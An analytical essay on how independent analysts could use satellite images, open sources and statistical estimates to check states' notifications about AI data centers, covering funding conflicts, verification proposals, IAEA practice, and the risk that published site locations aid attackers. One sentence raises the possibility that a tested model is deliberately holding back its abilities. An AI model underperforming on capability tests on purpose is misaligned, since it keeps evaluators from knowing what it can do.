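The Washington Post dealt with the same problem in May. Iranian state-affiliated media had published satellite images of damaged American bases. To verify them, the Post's reporters compared them with older Planet images and newer but coarser Sentinel-2 images. Kelevitch writes that the reporters located 128 Iranian images and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. They found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

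The comparison suggested that Iran's images were genuine, but they were incomplete. The reporters found ten more damaged structures in Planet's older images that Iran's did not show. A state in a dispute can mislead by choosing which images to release, even if it alters none of them. Analysts of AI data centers could use the Post's method to check that a hall in a Chinese or American image exists, but not a row of small coolers.

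### Epoch AI and OpenAI's money

Even if the analysts had a secure supply of images, A could say that they work for its rivals. Epoch AI's largest early funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, whose computing capacity Epoch AI estimates. A grantmaker like this gains nothing directly from a wrong figure for a data center, but B should still know about the connection.

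Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, and one such project damaged its reputation. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on it. Earlier models had scored about 2 percent. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

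Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, conceded in January 2025 that the organization had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. The contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding some solutions to test models independently. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors from the start who was funding a project and who would see the data.

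The promise addresses the main fault, but it came after the secrecy had served OpenAI's interests. The contract is more worrying for a checker of notifications, because an analyst who has agreed not to name a client can't prove independence from that client, however careful the work is.

Epoch AI has since shown that it will publish findings unfavorable to its client, OpenAI, which counts in its favor. In April 2025 it tested the publicly released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent. Differences in the model, the computing allowed and the set of problems could explain much of the gap between that score and OpenAI's, so the result did not show that OpenAI had lied. Epoch AI also forecasts that OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County will be fully running well after the date OpenAI's partners advertised.

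Epoch AI's best safeguard against bias is its openness, since a reader who suspects it of favoring OpenAI can redo its estimate for Abilene. Openness is less effective against bias in what Epoch AI chooses to study, because readers can't check reports it decided not to write.

### Firms that sell to investors

SemiAnalysis and SynMax sell information to investors and to companies in the industries they cover, which can include the companies they assess. Some people see having paying clients as a guarantee of quality. A fund that buys shares because an analyst said a data center was on time will lose money if it is late, and may cancel its subscription. A philanthropist who funds a public database might never notice the error. SemiAnalysis's warning about the Denton campus was valuable to clients because it was correct and came before CoreWeave reported its results.

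Clients reward accuracy only on questions that affect their profits. An investor may care a lot about whether a site in Texas opens this quarter or next, and very little about whether Huawei's campus at Horinger has 50,000 or 120,000 H100e. B might care much more about the second question, but an analyst who got it wrong would not lose business.

Paying clients also want to know things before other people do. Suppose a fund can make $5 million if it learns a week early that a data center is late, and nothing once everybody knows. It would pay the analyst to withhold the finding for that week. B could tolerate the delay if the analyst then published the finding. But a client may want it kept private for good, in which case B would never learn what the analyst found.

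A client can also profit from a particular answer. A fund that has bet against a developer's shares would welcome a report of delays, and a developer trying to borrow money would want a report that its projects are on schedule. Access to sites creates a milder conflict of interest. SemiAnalysis learned a good deal from its tour of Envision's data center in Ulanqab, and a firm that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

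None of this shows that either firm has slanted a result. Their use of different baseline dates is enough to explain their published disagreement over delays in 2026. But a reader can't rule out bias without knowing who the clients are and what they stand to gain.

Hunterbrook Media, which has an investment affiliate, offers one model of disclosure. In its article on the Red Sea images, it disclosed that the affiliate held no related positions at the time of publication and warned that this could change. Such a notice helps readers decide how skeptical to be, though it doesn't remove the incentive. For an AI agreement, B could go further and require analysts to name every client with a stake in the site. It could also fix the publication date in the contract before anyone knew the result, so that no client or government could suppress an unwelcome result.

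### Do people believe private images over their government?

Even accurate and independent findings are of little use if nobody believes them. *Private Eyes in the Sky*, a 2021 paper by Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examined how private satellite images affect public opinion. In a survey experiment, they gave randomly chosen groups different information and compared their answers. They found that images from outside the government could shift people's views of a foreign policy, and that images contradicting official claims could reduce support for it.

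This is encouraging for outside analysts because it suggests the public doesn't automatically side with its own leaders. The random assignment also makes the result more convincing than evidence from a real case such as Minab, where people who changed their minds about the school may have been persuaded by the videos or by later news of the military's own investigation. Nobody can separate those influences from that of the satellite images.

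But the experiment tested how citizens judge their own government, and B needs to know how officials would judge a foreign one. Unlike the survey respondents, officials have secret intelligence to compare with a private image, so the image may add little to what they already believe. They also have policies to defend, so a Chinese official might privately accept Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger and still be unable to say so.

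Nationality could matter as much as the evidence. An American official may readily believe an American analyst who contradicts China, while a Chinese official may dismiss the same analyst because of their nationality or funding. A more relevant experiment would show officials from both countries the same image of a data center and vary who had supplied it, who had analyzed it and who had paid. If Chinese officials trusted a finding much more when a Chinese analyst had also signed it, that would strongly support the kind of joint staffing that NRDC and the Soviet Academy used.

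Private images could also influence a government that refused to believe them. If A's own citizens, allies or investors found the images convincing, a false notification would do A more harm, even if its officials kept denying everything. The survey experiment supports this possibility for a country where people can see the images and criticize their leaders, but it is much weaker evidence for a country where the government controls the news.

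## What outside analysts could confirm in an AI notification

Even with a secure supply of images and no compromising clients, outside analysts could check only some of what State A might tell State B. Several published proposals for verifying AI agreements use satellite images and other open sources, mostly to check buildings. They rely on inspectors or special hardware to find out what the computers inside are doing.

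### What the verification proposals say

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and training runs. Five need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five need inspectors or modified chips. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable and to come before the violator gains a real advantage. Outside analysts can often give such a warning about a large data center, but not about a training run.

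Most of these methods are meant for governments, but the paper cites a private group as a precedent. Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to show new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Wasil and colleagues concede that remote methods are weak against violations in software and determined efforts to hide a site. They suggest that an AI agreement could ban interference with remote sensing, as the START nuclear treaties did. To prevent restrictions like those of 2026, the ban would also have to cover pressure on the companies that sell images.

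In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to tracking data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so following the chips from the factory should be easier than searching the world for data centers. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none left. Outside analysts couldn't do any of this, though their estimates of chip sales might help inspectors find discrepancies.

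Harack, Trager and colleagues give remote observation a supporting role in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford. Such observation makes it riskier to leave a large site out of a declaration. But the same chips can do many kinds of work, so knowing a site's size and hardware doesn't show whether its owner is following agreed rules. The researchers point out that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because a state could not hide a naval buildup. A large data center is similarly hard to hide, but a training run is easier to conceal.

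Harack and colleagues also distinguish verification from confidence-building measures, which states do not intend to verify. A bare duty to notify could easily be a confidence-building measure. State A might accept it because it brings no inspectors, and state B would then have only outside analysts and its own intelligence services to check what A said.

### How the nuclear agency uses outside evidence

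The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long compared what a state reports with what its own staff collect through inspections and other fieldwork, and with other information, including open sources. About once a year, it concludes whether the state has met its obligations. Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the agency's tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*.

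An internal database collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. The analyst for that country confirms or discards the item, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency also has its own satellite imagery team and uses images to check states' reports and plan inspections.

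Outsiders can supply evidence, but the agency judges what it means. A think tank's report may enter the database, where an agency analyst can compare it with the state's declaration. The think tank can't do this because declarations are confidential. The agency can also send inspectors to investigate a discrepancy.

A and B would have no inspectors' findings to compare with A's notification, so they would rely on the same satellite image much more than the IAEA does, although it would be no better as evidence. B would have to decide how much of A's notification to show the analysts. An analyst who doesn't know what A declared can't tell whether a finding contradicts it, but is also less likely to adjust an estimate to match it.

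### Eight possible notifications

The table shows what outside analysts could do with eight statements that A might make. It assumes that the analysts can get sharp images and that A does not let them inside.

| A's statement | Could outsiders confirm it? | Could they contradict it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A data center exists at this place | Yes, if it is large | Yes, if images show empty or unfinished ground |
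| It began operating on this date | Roughly, often only to within months | Only if it was plainly unfinished on that date |
| It has this much IT power | Roughly | Only if the figure is far off |
| It holds this many chips of this type | No, only that the number is plausible | Only if the site lacks the power or cooling for them |
| This company uses it | Rarely, without a disclosure | Rarely, without a disclosure |
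| A training run has started there | No | Only if the site could not support the run |
| This model has, or lacks, a certain ability | If it has the ability and they can test it | If it supposedly lacks the ability and they can test it |
| No other such data centers exist | No | Yes, by finding one |

In the chip row, weak evidence can still rule something out. At Stargate Abilene, each chip accounts for about 2,060 watts of IT power. If A declared 500,000 chips of the same kind, the site would need about 1,030 MW to run them all. Visible cooling for only 300 MW would show that A could not be running them all there, though some might be idle.

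Identifying who uses AI chips is hard even when their owner is known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* points out that Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but do not give all of them to their leading AI laboratories. An analyst who correctly identified a Google building could still be wrong to conclude that Google DeepMind was using it.

Statements about models are different because outsiders check them by testing software. If a model is public and A says it can solve a certain kind of problem, anyone can test that claim. If A says the model can't help design a weapon, one successful test would refute the claim, but a hundred failures would not prove it, because the testers may have used poor prompts or the model may be holding back. Scher and Thiergart add that B would need to know that the tested model is the one A uses. If A keeps the model private, outsiders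 can do little to check either claim.

### When an estimate disagrees with a declared 500 MW

Suppose A declares a data center with 500 MW of IT power and an outside analyst estimates 700 MW. Whether B should worry depends on how often analysts would produce such an estimate when the declaration is honest. Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a rough answer.

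The calculation needs three assumptions. A and the analyst must both mean IT power. The analyst must be as likely to estimate too high as too low. And the errors must be log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value follows a bell curve. The middle 80 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its center, so:

Standard deviation = ln(1.4) / 1.28 = 0.263

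An estimate of 700 MW is 1.4 times the declared figure, or 1.28 standard deviations too high. About 10 percent of estimates for an honest 500 MW site would be at least that high. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, twice the declared figure:

ln(2) / 0.263 = 2.64 standard deviations

Only about 0.4 percent of estimates would be that high or higher. The next table shows the same calculation for sites larger than A declared.

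| True IT power (MW) | Chance of an estimate of 700 MW or more | Chance of an estimate of 1,000 MW or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 (an honest declaration) | 10% | 0.4% |
| 700 | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

If B complained at every estimate of 700 MW or more, it would wrongly dispute one honest declaration in ten. If it complained only at estimates of 1,000 MW or more, it would miss half the cases in which A had declared only half the site's power.

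The chance that A is honest could be much higher than 0.4 percent. Suppose that one declaration in 100 gives half the true power and the rest are accurate. Among the sites with estimates of at least twice the declared figure, only about 55 percent would have false declarations. The rest would be honest sites whose estimates were too high by chance, which is rare for any one site but adds up because most sites are honest. B would have good reason to ask A for an explanation, but the chance that A had lied would still be close to even.

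Large errors are probably also more common than the bell curve implies. Under these assumptions, an estimate would be three times too high at about one site in 70,000. But Epoch AI's cooling model was off by at least that much at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, one of roughly 100 sites in the database.

Errors may also be larger where analysts have only images. If 80 percent of their estimates fell within a factor of two of the true capacity, they would estimate an honestly declared 500 MW site at 1,000 MW or more 10 percent of the time.

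B might try to reduce the uncertainty by averaging estimates from four analysts. If their errors were independent, averaging on the logarithmic scale would halve the standard deviation. The chance of estimating an honestly declared site at 700 MW or more would then fall from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent.

But analysts who use the same cooling model share its errors. If the model overestimates a certain cooler by 30 percent, all four estimates will be 30 percent too high, and so will their average. If three quarters of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from the shared model, averaging four estimates would lower the standard deviation only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

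One estimate from a different kind of evidence would help more. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists study inferred that a new substation could deliver about 150 MW because it was about the same size as another whose planned capacity the local utility had published. This method does not depend on fans or on the cooling model. The utility's announcement that xAI would receive another 150 MW supports the inference, but it came before the study, so this wasn't a blind test.

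### Sites that nobody declared

Outside analysts now know of many more data centers than they did a year ago. Epoch AI started its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent, so between 21 and 70 percent was probably still missing.

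Most of the missing sites are probably not secret, since Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. But because it finds many sites through announcements and news reports, its chance of finding a deliberately hidden one is likely well below 46 percent.

Coverage also varies a lot by country. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were Chinese. It attributes this to what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building. If the United States and China each declared a complete list of sites, outside analysts could check the American list much more thoroughly.

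The coverage figure depends on Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide chip sales. If the estimate missed chips that a government secretly made or acquired, those chips would not count as missing from the database.

Researchers disagree about how easily a data center can escape notice, but much of the disagreement is about size. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that large sites are discoverable because their massive chillers are hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart are more concerned about smaller sites, whose power use and cooling would not stand out from those of ordinary buildings. They expect that a state could train one large model across many such sites and would accept the extra cost. Harack and colleagues assume the same so that their proposals would still work if it proved true.

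Better training methods make small sites more important. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A size limit that covered every worrying site when two states signed an agreement could miss many such sites a few years later.

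Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful that infrared images could reveal concealed data centers, since the heat is hard to mask. That may be true of large sites, but no one has yet properly tested thermal imaging on AI data centers. Insiders may be a better source. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs to work well, and analysts can use a tip to decide where to point a satellite. Harack and colleagues are less confident that such programs would work for secret, high-stakes projects, because a government can staff them with people it trusts.

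B could also estimate how many of A's chips are unaccounted for. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of A's chips B can account for, the fewer could be in use at secret sites. But this works only if B knows how many chips A has in total. Suppose outside estimates put A's stock at 4 to 8 million H100e, and A's declared sites hold 4 million. Then anywhere from zero to 4 million H100e could be unaccounted for. Better information on sales and smuggling might help B more than another year of searching satellite images.

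### Who would organize the analysts

The analysts could keep publishing what they find without being asked. They need no government's consent, and neither government can easily suppress a finding. Krawec proposes making this work more systematic with a public AI version of the IAEA's open-source database. She rates this highly feasible because independent researchers could create it without waiting for a treaty.

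Monitoring sites with satellite images would also be cheap by the standards of arms control. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a recent sharp image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of 100 sites would cost $1.2 million a year, plus salaries.

The two governments would lose control over the checking. Analysts would choose the sites, might define capacity differently from the agreement, and could publish an accusation before A had a chance to explain. Nobody would have to answer B's questions, and China would still be asked to trust mostly American organizations.

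A and B could instead commission a panel with analysts from both countries, as the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did in 1986. The governments would give the panel the notifications and agree on what terms such as "IT power" and "operating" mean. Panel members could make their estimates separately before comparing them, and publish any disagreement. The panel would report its findings, and the governments would decide whether A had broken the agreement.

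Finance offers a precedent for states assessing each other. Harack and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, in which groups of experts evaluate how well member countries comply with shared standards. A similar panel for AI would be easier to set up than an inspection system because its members could work from open sources.

But a panel needs the consent of both governments, and either could stop its work by withdrawing its members or its money. Analysts might also divide along national lines, and some might not be free to contradict their own government. And if A let the panel see its notifications only on condition that they stayed private, the public could not tell whether the panel had ignored a discrepancy.

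An international body that draws on outside analysts, as the IAEA does, could also keep declarations confidential, compare them with open sources and, if its members allowed it, send inspectors. Harack and colleagues think such institutions are particularly valuable for complicated agreements among three or more states. A and B might not need one for an agreement between just the two of them.

It would also take much longer to create. States worked on verification for decades before they agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the verification protocol for the 1991 START treaty ran to 500 pages. Krawec rates mandatory hardware inventories, one of the most useful things an AI agency could collect, as low in feasibility because no body yet has the power to demand them. She suggests starting with a research initiative, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. China is not an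 OECD member, though, so A and B might prefer a forum they both belong to.

Of these options, a panel seems best for a notification agreement between two rivals. It could start with a few declared sites, and others publishing on their own would make it harder for the panel to suppress an embarrassing finding. It would do little to find undeclared sites, which is the main reason A and B might eventually want a body with inspectors.

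### The objection that published locations help attackers

All of these arrangements depend on knowing where the data centers are, and that information could help someone attack or rob them. Epoch AI labels cooling equipment and backup power in its satellite views, and a saboteur could do a lot of damage by disabling either. Harack and colleagues warn that armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are. They add that even in peacetime, the locations could help someone plan a cyberattack.

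For large commercial sites, much of this information is already public. Companies announce the sites, local governments publish permits, and a rival state has its own satellites. A notification would also give B the location, so keeping it out of a public database would not hide it from B, the government A probably fears most.

This reply is less convincing about terrorists and thieves. They may lack the skill or patience to combine permits with satellite images, and a labeled map would spare them that work. Analysts could reduce the risk by publishing only the nearest city and the estimated capacity, and giving exact coordinates and labeled images to A and B. But then fewer people could check the analysts' work, as outsiders did when they corrected the mistake about the cotton mill at Hasakah.

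Military sites need a different solution. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors would learn less about that equipment. They also explore ways to monitor hardware closely without revealing where it is. If such a system worked, B could check A's most sensitive chips without knowing where they were, but outside analysts could not take part because they would not know where to look.
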